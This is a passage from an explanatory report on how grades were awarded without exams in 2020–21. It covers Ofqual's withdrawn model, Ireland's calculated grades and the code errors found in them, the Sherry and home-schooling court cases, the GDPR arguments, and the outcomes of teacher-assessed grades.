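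Evidence from the other models supports the same conclusion. The SQA's trial regression was about as inaccurate as Ofqual's model. Wales had real A level marks for most students and still had to withdraw its results.

But an objection to wrong grades also applies to teachers' estimates, about half of which had been right in earlier research. Without exams, any system would give many students the wrong grade, and the authorities could only influence how many and which ones.

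The task was also impossible only because the grading system had no student work to draw on. Williamson told the Covid Inquiry that earlier reforms had removed nearly all coursework, leaving no body of work on which to base another kind of assessment. Yet most schools had used mock exams or coursework to decide their CAGs. In its closing submissions to the inquiry, the Department for Education conceded that earlier planning might have led schools to collect evidence of students' performance, as they now do. Grades could then have been based on students' own work "rather than moderated by an algorithm". The department added, correctly, that nobody can know what would have happened. Still, its concession amounts to an admission that the task was impossible partly because nobody had prepared for a summer without exams.

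### The wrong aim

MacNamara's first criticism was of the policy's aim rather than the model. She wrote that the department's decision in March to prioritise resisting grade inflation "set the ground for a difficult summer", and that nobody had tested this aim at an early stage. She contrasted it with the furlough scheme, under which the state paid most of the wages of people who could not work during the pandemic. The government had been generous to those workers but had not asked whether it should be generous to students.

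Coles agreed, and blamed years of policy that had made avoiding grade inflation "almost a fixed point of belief". On this view, people blamed the model for a bad instruction that it had implemented correctly. When Williamson described the model as "clearly wrong", Dobbin replied that there was nothing wrong with it as such, because it was "doing what it said on the tin".

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, asked why people had been so concerned about grade inflation in an emergency they hoped would last only one year. Williamson replied that Ofqual had been set up "to be obsessed with grade inflation", and that politicians and civil servants had been saying the same thing for so long that they believed it. Dobbin reminded him that he had pushed for moderation too. He answered that the teaching unions, head teachers and the Labour Party had all wanted it.

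This is a reasonable defence of moderation, which Coles also wanted, but a weaker defence of the target that Williamson set, a distribution of grades similar to that of previous years.

In 2019, 25.2% of A level grades were an A or above. In 2020, the figure was 37.7% for the grades teachers submitted and 27.6% for those the model awarded. If the government had chosen a softer target of about 31.5%, halfway between the 2019 results and the teachers' grades, about 28,000 more grades would have been an A or above. But the boards would still have made about three fifths of the cut at that level, and some students would still have wrongly lost an A. Scotland's experience also suggests that a milder cut would still have been too severe.

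So the aim determined how many students had to lose a grade, and it explains much of the scale of the anger. With any target below the teachers' totals, the authorities would still have had to decide which students should lose out, and they had no good way to do that.

### A lack of consent

Taylor gave MPs a different explanation in September 2020. He defended the model's treatment of different groups and said the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept grades awarded this way. A method can be about as fair as any alternative and still fail because the people it affects never agreed to it.

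Ofqual had tended to assume that maintaining standards would also secure public confidence. Its current chief regulator, Bauckham, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it would be hard to secure confidence in a qualification whose standard varied greatly from year to year. In August 2020 the public showed much more concern about individual grades than about a steady standard. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the authorities should have considered public confidence at every stage, from deciding to use a model to explaining the results. It recommended being open about a model's limits and having outside experts challenge it, as the Royal Statistical Society had asked in spring 2020.

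Ofqual had a warning from its own consultation, where support fell sharply when it asked about relying on past results, and half of the students who replied opposed doing so.

Some evidence suggests that people were judging more than accuracy. The back-test implied that about a fifth of A level grades would be too low. In past research about a sixth of teachers' estimates were too low, and the proportion in 2020 was probably smaller because teachers were unusually generous. This improvement hardly seems large enough to explain why a national scandal gave way to relief. Students may have found it easier to accept a disappointing grade from someone who had taught them and read their work.

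It's hard to be sure of this, because hardly anyone's grade went down on 17 August. People rarely protest at a decision that gives them more, so the calm that followed is weak evidence that students regarded CAGs as fair. Applicants who lost a place to someone with an inflated grade mostly had no way of knowing.

Taylor's explanation also risks making a justified complaint sound like a failure of public relations. A student who produced A* work but received a calculated A would have had the wrong grade even if Ofqual had explained the model perfectly.

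### What would have made the grades legitimate

Philosophers and political scientists call an authority legitimate when people have good reason to accept its decisions, even those that go against them. The reason might be that its decisions usually turn out well, that its procedure was fair, or that someone identifiable made the decision and has to answer for it. Ordinary exams offer some of each, since marking is fairly reliable, everyone sits the same paper and can ask for a review, and it is clear who set the grade boundaries. Most students who do badly are upset with the result but don't dispute anyone's right to give it.

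National results in 2020 were close to those of earlier years, and the gaps between rich and poor students hardly changed. But an individual student's chance of getting the right grade was probably well below 61%, so students concerned about their own university places had little reason to be impressed by the national totals.

The lack of fair procedure was greater. Most students' work could affect their grade only through their rank in class. Ofqual consulted the public, but only after Williamson had chosen the aim and before anyone could say how many grades would be wrong. It published the error rates on the day students got their results. The appeal rules changed on 6 August, on 11 August and twice over the weekend of the protests, so students with a grievance could not find out what they would have to prove.

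There was also effectively no accountable decision-maker. MacNamara's list of causes included the department "not owning this problem enough", its relationship with an independent regulator, and the failure of No 10 and the Cabinet Office to hold either of them to account. Williamson told the Covid Inquiry that all his professional advice on qualifications came from Ofqual, and that its whole board would probably have resigned if he had told it to scrap the model and use CAGs. Johnson imagined that somebody must have thought about the balance between controlling grades and being fair to individuals, but he "wasn't privy to it at the time". Coles, who had read the official witness statements, called them "an extraordinary story of buck passing".

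It makes sense to keep ministers out of grading, because they would be tempted to raise grades before an election. That separation works when a regulator applies a standard everyone already knows. In 2020, however, someone had to decide how many students should get the wrong grade to keep national results steady. That was a political choice, and no minister or regulator ever publicly made it.

Better procedures and a clear line of responsibility would not have made the model's grades more accurate, so they would probably not have saved it, but they might have stopped the government from using it. A minister who had to announce in July that about four in ten A level grades would be wrong, and defend that figure in Parliament, would have had a strong reason to reconsider the alternatives.

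### What the witnesses still dispute

Coles and Williamson disagree about whether there was still time to change course in July. Coles told Jo Saxton, then Williamson's adviser and later Ofqual's chief regulator, that the department had three options: let the model run, direct Ofqual to do something different, or prepare a way to limit the damage, such as a proper appeals system. He preferred the second and thought it was still possible. An unsigned official note of his meeting with Williamson on 15 July records the minister's conclusion that no "immediately obvious and logical route" avoided all the problems. According to the department's account to MacNamara, Ofqual then told Williamson that it could not make the model more flexible. Ofqual's papers from that fortnight, and the exam boards' delivery schedules, should show whether Ofqual meant that a change was technically impossible or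 that it would be wrong.

They would also help assess Williamson's claim that Ofqual had been given scope to be more lenient and was institutionally unable to use it. His published direction asked for a distribution similar to previous years "as far as is possible", which leaves some room for leniency. It matters whether he or his officials told Ofqual before August how far above 2019 levels they would let grades rise.

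The witnesses also differ in their memories of when ministers knew about the problems. Johnson thought criticism surfaced only after the results came out. MacNamara recorded that many people had raised questions in June and July, and that the department received the first A level results, with comparisons to CAGs, on 9 August. Williamson remembered getting the detailed data only at about six o'clock on 12 August, the evening before results day. MacNamara and Williamson may both be right, if the department had national totals on the 9th and the breakdowns on the 12th. Even the totals would have shown how far the model had cut the grades teachers had submitted.

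No document can show whether a different model would have been much fairer, because the exams that would have tested it never took place. Researchers could partly answer the question by looking at students with the same final grades on the same university course, and comparing those whose calculated grades had been lower with those whose calculated grades had matched. If both groups did equally well in their degrees, the model was probably wrong to mark the first group down. If the first group did worse, their lower calculated grades had reflected something that their teachers missed or ignored. University results are an imperfect measure of what someone would have got in an A level two or three years earlier, but they at least reflect the student's own work.

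MacNamara had offered Johnson options for a formal inquiry into the lessons of that summer, but none was held. Johnson told Dobbin in 2025 that the lesson had been "pretty obvious". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry finished its hearings on children and young people in October 2025 and expects to publish its last three reports, including the one on children, in the first half of 2027 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026).

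## Ireland's revised scheme and the legal challenges

Ireland published its calculated grades on 7 September 2020, three weeks after England, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn theirs, and it kept them. After seeing the British protests, the Irish government had removed each school's past results from the model before using it. This avoided the main complaint in England, that students' grades depended on their school's past results, but a student from a school with an excellent record went to court because the model ignored that record.

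### Marks instead of grades

On 8 May the Irish government postponed the Leaving Certificate exams and offered calculated grades so that students could start college or work that autumn. In *Burke v The Minister for Education*, Ireland's chief justice, O'Donnell (2022), describes a scheme with four stages. Teachers estimated the percentage mark each student would have got in a subject and ranked the class. A second teacher of the subject and then the principal reviewed the estimates. Finally, the education department adjusted the marks to a national standard.

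Percentages show how far apart students are, which a ranking does not. If a teacher gave the top three students in a class 96%, 79% and 78%, the English model would have recorded them only as first, second and third. The Irish model could also use the 17-point gap. According to the Department of Education and Skills' *Leaving Certificate 2020* (2020), an outstanding student could therefore get a grade above the normal range at their school. The English model did not allow this for Maya, the made-up student at a school with no recent A*s.

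The department first planned to combine the schools' estimates and rankings with four other kinds of data:

- the 2020 students' results in the Junior Cycle exams, which Irish students take at about 15
- each school's Leaving Certificate results from 2017 to 2019
- national data linking earlier students' Junior Cycle results to their Leaving Certificate results
- the usual national spread of results in each subject.

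Ireland's revised scheme used Junior Cycle results much as Ofqual used GCSE results, to predict how a whole class would do rather than to grade individual students.

### Dropping the school record

Norma Foley, the education minister, had doubted the use of school records well before the British results came out. A senior official told the High Court that, in Foley's view, what candidates do in an exam hall "is their effort on the exam paper and nobody else's", according to The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process*. In late August, while critics in England were calling the model there a postcode lottery, Foley directed the department to leave school records out, and the government agreed on 1 September.

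The government also relied less on the national spread of results. It decided not to use a "mapping tool" that would have fitted the 2020 marks to the pattern of earlier years. Flood reports in *Student fails to overturn calculated grades from the 2020 Leaving Certificate* that the tool would have lowered about 58% of grades.

National grades therefore rose. In a normal year, 5.8% of grades are H1s, the top grade at higher level. Schools' estimates would have raised that to 13.8%, and the final figure was just over 9%. Ireland kept about two fifths of the increase in H1s that its schools had estimated, whereas the English model had kept about a fifth of the estimated increase in grades at A or above. The government added 1,250 college places on courses in high demand.

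This was close to the softer target that England never tried, and the government did not have to withdraw the results. It's hard to know which change made the difference. Irish students also couldn't see their schools' estimates until 14 September, a week after the results and three days after the first college offers, so they couldn't immediately tell who had lost marks.

Leaving out schools' past results made the model less accurate. Suppose two schools have students with identical Junior Cycle results, and both estimate that 20% of their physics students will get an H1. The first school normally gets 20% and the second 10%, so the first estimate is realistic and the second is generous. Without past results, the model cannot tell them apart. If it lowers both to 15%, students at the first school lose grades they would probably have earned. The English model would have kept the first school's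 advantage in full.

The department reported that the attainment gap had narrowed and that the model had no adverse effect on disadvantaged schools. These findings don't show whether the model treated schools with strong records correctly. A gap can narrow because poorer students get fairer grades, or because the model lowers accurate estimates at successful schools along with inflated ones.

### Errors in the code

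On 30 September, more than three weeks after results day, the department announced that it had found two errors in the program that standardised the marks. Both concerned the Junior Cycle data. The program should have measured each student's earlier performance by their results in Irish, English, maths and their two best other subjects. A single line of code, written by the department's contractor Polymetrika International, made it use their two weakest other subjects instead.

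A student might have scored 70 in Irish, 75 in English and 65 in maths, with 90 and 85 in their two best other subjects and 60 and 50 in their two weakest. Their average should have been 77, but the program would have calculated 64 because it used the two weakest subjects instead of the two best. This would have made a class of such students look much weaker than it was, while barely affecting a class whose students did about equally well in everything. This may be why the errors made some grades too low and others too high.

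The second error was that the program included results in a civics course that the design excluded. The department then hired Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit that specialises in educational measurement, to review the code. ETS reported a third error on 3 October. For students who had not taken all three core subjects, the program should have used a national average, but it used the student's next best subject. ETS also questioned how the program handled marks at the extremes of the scale, but concluded that this had no meaningful effect on results.

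The department corrected the three errors, reran all the data and raised the grades of 6,100 students, about one in ten. Of these, 5,408 went up by one grade in one subject, 621 in two subjects and 71 in three or more. Students whose grades had been too high kept them. The college admissions service had already sent out three rounds of offers, so it had to work out who would have qualified for a different course and offer them a place, if necessary for the following year.

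Letting the excessive grades stand was humane, but an undeserved grade could have taken a college place from someone else.

ETS's task was to check that the code followed the design. Its review therefore gave no assurance that the design produced the right grades.

Appeals would probably not have exposed the Irish errors. They were free, but covered only mistakes in recording and processing data. Students could not challenge their teachers' estimates or the model's design, or submit any of their work. The department's checks included whether the class ranking had stayed the same and whether students with equal estimates had received equal marks. A class could pass both checks even if every mark in it was too low. Applications to appeal had also closed on 16 September, two weeks before the department announced the errors. As in England, students could sit an exam that autumn and keep the better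 grade, but this was too late for college that year.

### Freddie Sherry's case

Freddie Sherry was a student at Belvedere College, a private school whose students usually do well in the Leaving Certificate. His teachers' estimates were worth 542 points for college entry. Standardisation reduced this to 487, and he missed a place to study pharmacy at Trinity College Dublin, according to Newstalk's *High Court dismisses legal challenge on Leaving Cert calculated grades process*. His challenge became the lead case for more than 60 others.

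Sherry argued that the department had promised to take school records into account and that he was entitled to rely on that promise. His lawyers said the minister had "jettisoned" her commitment to fairness (BreakingNews.ie's *Legal Challenge Begins Into Leaving Cert Calculated Grading Process*). They also produced draft models that she had known about days before her decision. They claimed that one draft showed downgrades of up to 70% in some subjects at Belvedere, while schools with weak records gained from the exclusion of past results (The Irish Times' *Model would have seen some Leaving Cert grades fall 70%, court hears*). The state replied that this was not the final model and that Belvedere had done better in 2020 than in earlier years (BreakingNews.ie's *Row over Leaving Cert grades reaches High Court*).

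Mr Justice Charles Meenan heard the case over about five weeks and dismissed it on 2 March 2021, though he accepted several of Sherry's points. Expert witnesses had told him that school records were a significant source of information, and he found that the department would have used them if the minister had not intervened. He also accepted that the minister had gone back on some public commitments.

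He nevertheless ruled against Sherry. He held that choosing the model was a policy decision for the government, and that a court had neither the jurisdiction nor the competence to say which option was best. The system had to be acceptable to the public as well as statistically accurate, and the minister could give up some accuracy for acceptance. Even if the minister had treated Sherry unfairly, the public interest would have justified the change.

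Meenan also found that Sherry had not shown any unfairness. Belvedere's estimates for his subjects were 5% to 30% above its earlier results, so it was "not at all surprising" that his marks fell. Restoring the school records and the mapping tool would not have changed his marks much.

This last finding weakens Sherry's case but does not fully refute his complaint. If the revised model left Sherry's marks almost unchanged but raised those of other applicants, he could still have lost his place because of the revision. But the same change presumably helped students whom the original model would have marked down because of their schools.

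Sherry's complaint was the opposite of the one made by English students at schools with weak results. They objected that earlier students' failures had lowered their grades, while he objected that he got no credit for earlier students' success. If a student's grade should never depend on what other people achieved, the English students were right and Sherry was wrong. If school records are legitimate evidence, Sherry and Ofqual both had a reasonable argument.

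A scheme that used past results only to check how generously a school estimates, without capping any student's grade, would probably not have helped Sherry, because Belvedere's 2020 estimates were so far above the school's past results. Those past results also could not have shown whether his teachers had overestimated him or only his classmates.

### The home-schooled students

Two students who had studied at home won their cases. Elijah Burke had been taught by his mother, a registered teacher who also marked state exams. The department refused him calculated grades because a parent could not give an unbiased estimate. At a school, a teacher whose own child was in the class could pass the child's work to a colleague to estimate the grade, but the department had provided no equivalent for students taught at home.

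Naomi Power had learned from her mother and private tutors. The department turned her down because none of them had ever been a registered teacher, although one of her tutors had a PhD in biomedical chemistry. Unregistered teachers could supply estimates in some recognised institutions, though.

The department made these rules because calculated grades depended on someone's judgement of the student, and an unchecked estimate from a parent would have been hard to trust. It also argued that arranging an independent assessment for Burke would give him something school students could not have. Meenan, who later decided Sherry's case, rejected this argument on 19 August 2020. According to the Nanovic Institute, a European studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, he saw no real difference between asking an independent teacher to look at Burke's work and asking a colleague to do so in a school.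 He also held that nobody could call the evidence unreliable before examining it. He ruled in Power's favour that September.

Outside teachers then assessed both students' work, and both received grades and started college that autumn. The government appealed anyway, to settle the law. In March 2021 the Court of Appeal found the exclusion disproportionate. The court drew on the later grades, which showed that usable evidence had existed (Flood, *Minister for Education loses appeal against providing calculated grades for home-schooled students*). On 24 January 2022 the Supreme Court held that the exclusion was an "impermissible" interference with the family's constitutional freedom to educate children at home (The Irish Times, *Minister loses appeal over calculated grades for home-schooled students*).

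Few people were in this position. Of 929 candidates with no school or recognised centre, 549 had received at least one grade through the department's special arrangements, and some of the others had never applied. The cases still help to show what a court could do about calculated grades. Burke and Power asked for someone to look at their work, which a judge could order without choosing between statistical models, whereas Sherry wanted the court to find fault with the model itself.

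The state had argued that judges could intervene only if ministers showed "clear disregard" for the constitution. Irish Legal News' *Minister's decision to exclude home-schooled students from calculated grades scheme declared invalid* reports that the Supreme Court appeared to overturn this principle of deference. That might have made a case like Sherry's easier to bring, but probably not easier to win, because he had relied mainly on broken commitments rather than on a constitutional right like the family's, and he had also lost on the facts.

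### Was a calculated grade an automated decision?

In 2020 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applied in the UK. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

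Losing a university place because of an A level grade is a significant effect, so the argument in England was mainly about the word "solely" in Article 22. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a London A level student supported by the campaign group Foxglove, threatened to take Ofqual to court, partly on data protection grounds. Privacy Kit's newsletter *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades* (2020) scathingly summarises Ofqual's answer to the Article 22 argument as a claim that there was no automated decision because a person had looked at the results after the calculation.

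On the usual reading of Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person only looks at the results. The law lecturer Malgorzata Cyndecka, in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, explains that the human involvement must be meaningful, for instance when a reviewer considers other factors before making the final decision. Writing about the IB, she argues that teachers' predictions did not take its grades outside Article 22, because the predictions were inputs to a calculation that was still automated.

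Ofqual could have made a better argument than the one Privacy Kit describes. A teacher's ranking is a judgement about the student, not just data entry, and it decided who got which of a class's grades. But the teacher who ranked a student could not choose the grade, and the exam board staff who issued it had not seen the student's work. For most students, then, no person decided what grade their work deserved. Students in the smallest classes simply got their teachers' grades, so Article 22 would hardly have applied to them. The law might therefore have protected a student in a class of 20 but not one in a class of three.

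Ofqual might also have argued that its legal powers authorised automated grading. It would then have had to show suitable safeguards, but its appeals process did not let students ask anyone to reconsider their grade in light of their work. A court could well have found that inadequate. However, the Nanovic Institute notes that withdrawing the model on 17 August prevented legal action in the UK, and no court ruled on how Article 22, which the UK has since rewritten, applied to the grades.

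### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

Unlike the English critics, Norway's data protection authority relied on the GDPR's general principles that personal data must be accurate and used fairly and transparently. These principles apply whether or not a human takes part in a decision, so the authority did not need to show that the grades were solely automated.

In August 2020 the authority notified the IB that it intended to order new grades. According to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, the authority considered it unfair to adjust a student's grade because of how others at the school had done. It also objected that schools new to the IB had less history to draw on, and that the IB had not explained how much weight each factor carried. It considered the grades inaccurate because the school adjustment might not reflect the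 student's own ability.

The accuracy argument is the most difficult. Cyndecka cites *Nowak*, a 2017 case in which the EU's highest court treated a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments as personal data. With an exam script, someone can check whether the examiner mixed up two candidates or lost a page. A calculated grade replaces an exam nobody sat, so there is no true result to compare it with. The authority could show that the method was likely to produce errors, but not which Norwegian students had the wrong grade. The authority's fairness argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone would have scored.

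The IB had until 21 August to respond. On 17 August, the day England withdrew its model, the IB announced an adjustment to its results. Protests were under way in several countries, so the change can't be attributed to Norway alone, and it was unclear whether the adjustment would satisfy the Norwegian authority. The IB also denied breaking the law and disputed the authority's right to investigate. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) explains that the IB has its headquarters in Switzerland, outside the EU's data protection system, so each national authority would be able to act for its own residents. The IB's lawyers said the relevant office was in Cardiff, which would have put the UK's Information Commissioner in charge.

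The Information Commissioner's Office said it was in contact with both sides. The IB had submitted its model to Ofqual before using it, which further complicated matters in Britain. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, suggested that Ofqual might share legal responsibility for the IB's use of students' data, but nobody tested that idea either.

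The Norwegian authority does not seem to have issued a final order. The last public record of the case is the University of Bergen's *Invitation to guest lecture with Tobias Judin*, for a March 2021 lecture by the authority's head of international work. In it, Judin objects that students had been "confined to a particular segment based on the historical results of their school".

### What the courts decided

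Judges therefore ruled on only some of the arguments about calculated grades:

| Argument | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a school's strong record is unlawful | Rejected by Ireland's High Court, 2021 |
| Refusing home-schooled students a grade without assessing their work is unlawful | Upheld by Ireland's Supreme Court, 2022 |
| Using a school's weak record is unfair to the individual student | Norwegian authority provisionally agreed, no court ruling |
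| A calculated grade can be inaccurate personal data | Norwegian authority provisionally agreed, no court ruling |
| The English grades were solely automated decisions | No ruling |

In Sherry, Meenan ruled that the Irish government could leave school records out, but he did not rule that using them would have been unlawful. His view that judges should leave such choices to ministers could equally have led him to uphold a decision to use the records.

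## What happened when teachers' grades replaced the models

Irish judges left the choice of model to ministers in Sherry's case, but by the time they ruled, ministers in England had abandoned models altogether. Nearly all English students received their teachers' grades in August 2020, and teachers set the grades from the start in 2021. Those two years show how human judgement performed in place of a model, although there were no summer exams to check the grades against.

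### Who gained from the 2020 grades

*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021), a study for Ofqual, compared CAGs with the exam results of 2018 and 2019. It covered 18-year-olds taking three A levels, who received about 420,000 grades in 2020, and allowed for differences in GCSE results, background, school and subject. On a scale from 0 (U) to 6 (A*), the average grade was 3.60 in 2018, 3.55 in 2019 and 4.06 in 2020, a rise of about half a grade. GCSE grades rose by a similar amount.

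Before adjusting for those differences, A level grades rose by 0.55 of a grade at independent schools, 0.51 at mainstream state schools, 0.40 at grammar schools and 0.39 at sixth-form colleges. They rose by 0.77 in small subject groups, compared with 0.47 in others. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers of small groups had less consistent past results to guide them and gave students the benefit of the doubt. Subject and type of school accounted for most of this difference. Still, teachers' grades were unusually generous in the smallest groups, which Ofqual had exempted from its model.

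These averages understate generosity at strong schools, because students who would have got an A*, the top grade, anyway could not gain from a generous teacher. When Stratton and colleagues divided students into fifths by their GCSE results, the average rise increased from 0.45 of a grade in the bottom fifth to 0.55 in the second-highest, then fell to 0.48 in the top fifth. Schools with weaker intakes also gained more than those with stronger ones. A small average rise is therefore poor evidence that a school graded strictly.

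The limit on how far grades could rise matters most for independent schools. After allowing for other differences, their average grade rose by about 0.06 more than that of mainstream state schools. But their students' odds of an A or better rose from 1.29 times those of similar students at mainstream state schools in 2019 to 1.98 times in 2020. Ninomiya's *Reshuffling University Access* used records from nearly 4,000 schools and found that those with weaker past results raised grades more. After allowing for how much room each school had to raise grades, however, it found that high-performing schools had been more generous.

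The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects for both private school and disadvantaged students* measures the rise another way. It compares the gap between predicted and final grades in 2020 with the gap in earlier years, using data on 941,708 applicants from 2017 to 2020. Teachers had predicted the 2020 grades for university applications in January, before anyone knew exams would be cancelled. Final grades in 2020 were about a third of a grade higher than the predictions would normally imply. In psychology the figure was 0.41 at private schools and 0.25 at state schools. State schools with many disadvantaged students also had larger rises than other state schools, probably because they started from lower grades.

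### Boys, girls and past results

At A level, boys normally do slightly better than girls with the same GCSE results and background. Their lead was between 0.22 and 0.24 of a grade in 2018 and 2019, but only 0.06 in the 2020 centre assessment grades (CAGs). Teachers may have slightly favoured girls, or girls may really have been catching up. Teachers told Ofqual that boys were more likely to make a "last minute push" before exams, which was hard to include in a grade when exams were cancelled.

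The model would not have fully corrected a bias towards girls, because it relied on the same teachers' rankings.

Teachers' grades also followed students' past results more closely than exam results do. The correlation between GCSE and A level results was 0.56 in 2019 and 0.60 in 2020. Stratton and colleagues could not tell whether teachers had filtered out some of the luck involved in exams, such as which questions came up, or had relied too much on what students had achieved two years earlier and missed some who had improved.

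They concluded that CAGs had introduced no substantial bias, because the differences between groups were very close to those of earlier years. But Ninomiya found that within the same course in 2020, girls, white students and students with parents in better-paid jobs got higher grades than the exam pattern would suggest. Anders, Macmillan and colleagues reported survey evidence that students with graduate parents had benefited unfairly. *How do teacher-assessed grades differ from exam grades for ethnic minority students?* (Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe, 2025), a study of GCSEs, concluded that ethnic minority students had probably received slightly higher grades in maths and lower grades in English than exams would have given them.

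Some of these findings are compatible, because schools in poor areas could raise their grades more than other schools while teachers within each school favoured better-off students. A comparison of rich and poor students nationally would then show little change. The Ofqual study also had no data on whether parents were graduates or what they earned, only on neighbourhood deprivation and free school meals.

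### Teacher-assessed grades in 2021

In January 2021 schools closed to most pupils again and the government cancelled that summer's exams. This time it ruled out an algorithm. Lee (2021) explains in *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis* that teachers had forecast exam results in 2020, but in 2021 they graded what students had learned. Because students had missed different amounts of teaching, teachers assessed them only on material they had been taught, according to the Department for Education. Schools had to keep evidence for these teacher-assessed grades (TAGs), and exam boards checked samples of it.

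Every grade therefore rested on the student's own work, which was what critics of the 2020 model had wanted. The share of high grades rose again:

| Summer | How England set A level grades | A or above (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2 |
| 2020 | Model, withdrawn | 27.6 |
| 2020 | Higher of CAG and calculated grade | 38.1 |
| 2021 | TAGs | 44.3 |
| 2022 | Exams with generous grade boundaries | 35.9 |
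| 2023 | Exams with boundaries near the 2019 standard | 26.5 |

In 2021, about 70% of grades at independent schools were an A or above, compared with about 39% at comprehensives. The gap had grown from about 24 percentage points in 2019 to about 28 in the final grades of 2020 and 31 in 2021.

Ninomiya found that independent schools graded much more leniently in the second year. Most other schools graded about as generously as before, but those that had been strict in 2020 became more lenient. This would make sense if strict schools had seen their students lose university places to applicants from generous schools.

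Independent schools' GCSE grades were also higher than expected in both 2020 and 2021, according to Schools Week's *Private schools over inflated GCSEs during Covid, analysis suggests*. The analysts weren't sure why, but one theory is that private school pupils lost less teaching during the pandemic. This could explain part of the 2021 gap, since that year's teacher-assessed grades measured what students had learned, so teacher bias is harder to isolate in 2021 than in 2020.

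Most people seem to have accepted teacher-assessed grades (TAGs). For *The impact of COVID-19 on 2020 to 2021 assessment arrangements*, Isaacs and Murphy (2022) ran 50 focus groups and 63 interviews with students, parents and teachers. Most participants were happy with the method and the resulting grades, but home-educated students were less satisfied because many couldn't get a TAG or had trouble arranging the assessments. However, the participants were volunteers, and the grades were unusually high.

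Exams returned in 2022. Ofqual set that year's grading standard about midway between those of 2019 and 2021, then moved close to the 2019 standard in 2023. England has held exams every summer since. *What people working in schools and colleges need to know before exams* (2026), Ofqual's guide to the 2027 arrangements, came out in September 2026.

The gradual return made the change less abrupt, but it couldn't make grades comparable across years. A student who got a B in 2023 might well have got an A two years earlier. The Department for Education made this point to the Covid Inquiry when it argued that controlling grade inflation was itself a matter of fairness.

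### How the students got on afterwards

Higher grades got more students into selective universities. FE Week reports that the universities with the highest entry requirements accepted 103,010 young people in 2021, 28% more than in 2019. *Highlights from research on the progression of Key Stage 4 and 5 cohorts* (Vidal Rodeiro and Lim, 2025) uses national records to compare 285,215 students who finished school or college in 2020 with 273,390 who finished in 2019. The share who went to university and stayed at least six months barely changed, from 59.1% in the 2019 group to 59.9% in the 2020 group. Among these students, the share who went to one of the 24 research universities in the Russell Group rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

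It is less clear who benefited. The University of Cambridge study found that students whose grades rose more were more likely to get into their first-choice course, and its lead author, Konstantina Maragkou, called the system a "leveller" for some disadvantaged students. Ninomiya found only a limited effect on disadvantaged students' access to selective universities. In *Beyond teacher assessed grades*, Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues (2026) ranked courses by how hard they were to get into. Private school students already got onto courses about 10 percentiles higher than equally able state school students did. The 2020 and 2021 grades slightly widened that gap and narrowed the gap between men and women.

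There is little sign that large numbers of students took courses that were too hard for them. In Vidal Rodeiro and Lim's figures, the share who started further or higher education but left within six months rose from 3.0% to 3.3% among all students. Among only those who started, it rose from about 4.3% to 4.6%, or some 600 extra students. This small rise may have had nothing to do with grades, because the 2020 students began their courses under Covid restrictions, with much of their teaching online.

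Advance HE (2022), a charity that supports universities, reported that the proportion of students continuing their courses was not substantially different from other years. SchoolsCompared, a website for parents, reported in 2023 that withdrawals had risen by more than 20% since before the pandemic, citing Student Loans Company figures. Neither source separates students who needed a generous grade to get in from those who would have got in anyway, and the number of withdrawals can rise simply because there are more students.

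Two studies reached different conclusions about the younger students who received teachers' grades at GCSE. Tuckett and colleagues found that these students were less likely than earlier ones to complete courses at A level standard, although 67.5% of those with the weakest past results still did so. Vidal Rodeiro and Lim found that the share of students who dropped at least one planned qualification fell from 58.7% among the 2017 GCSE students to 47.4% among those of 2020. The studies measured different outcomes, since a student can drop one subject and still complete a course. Vidal Rodeiro and Lim took students' plans from a census of schools with sixth forms, so their figures may miss problems at colleges.

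Degree results would be a better test. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, measures the share of graduates who get a first or upper second, the two highest classes of degree. But a national figure can't show how students admitted on generous grades performed, and Vidal Rodeiro and Lim still listed university performance as an open question in 2025.

The evidence cannot show whether teachers' grades or calculated grades better predicted students' later results. *Predictive validity of A-level grades and teacher-predicted grades* (McManus, Woolf and colleagues, 2021) found that, before 2020, teachers' predictions forecast medical students' later results only about two-thirds as well as real A-level grades did, but that comparison did not include a model. The records needed to check both teachers' grades and calculated grades against degree results exist. ADR UK's *Evaluation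 of centre assessment grades and grading gaps in summer 2020* describes research that compared individual candidates' centre assessment grades, which came from teachers, with their calculated grades.

### If exams were cancelled again

England currently plans to use teachers' grades backed by evidence that schools collect in advance. Ofqual and the Department for Education made this arrangement long-term after a consultation in 2023, and Ofqual (2026) was still presenting it to school exam staff that January.

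Ofqual's *Guidance on collecting evidence of student performance* (2025) asks schools to hold one set of mock exams under exam-like conditions. Students should work alone, under supervision and to time, without having seen the questions beforehand. Teachers should base the papers on exam board material where possible, mark them with the boards' mark schemes and keep every script or a copy. Disabled students should get the same support as in a real exam. The arrangements apply only if the government cancels exams nationally, so a school that loses teaching time because of a flood cannot use them.

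These rules deal with several objections that Ofqual officials raised in August 2020, when the government suddenly promised appeals based on mock exams. Students should now know beforehand that a mock could count, and if Maya got a poor grade, someone could read her script.

Ofqual has neither announced nor ruled out a statistical adjustment for these grades. Teachers may tell students what grade a mock suggests, but they cannot turn it into a final grade unless exams are cancelled and Ofqual issues further rules. Ofqual has therefore not settled the hardest question, which is how to stop schools that grade generously from gaining an advantage over strict ones. Schools also had students' work in 2021, but grades rose further than in 2020. The mock scripts would help only if exam boards had the time and authority to re-mark enough of them and change the grades.

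### Criticisms that apply to teachers too

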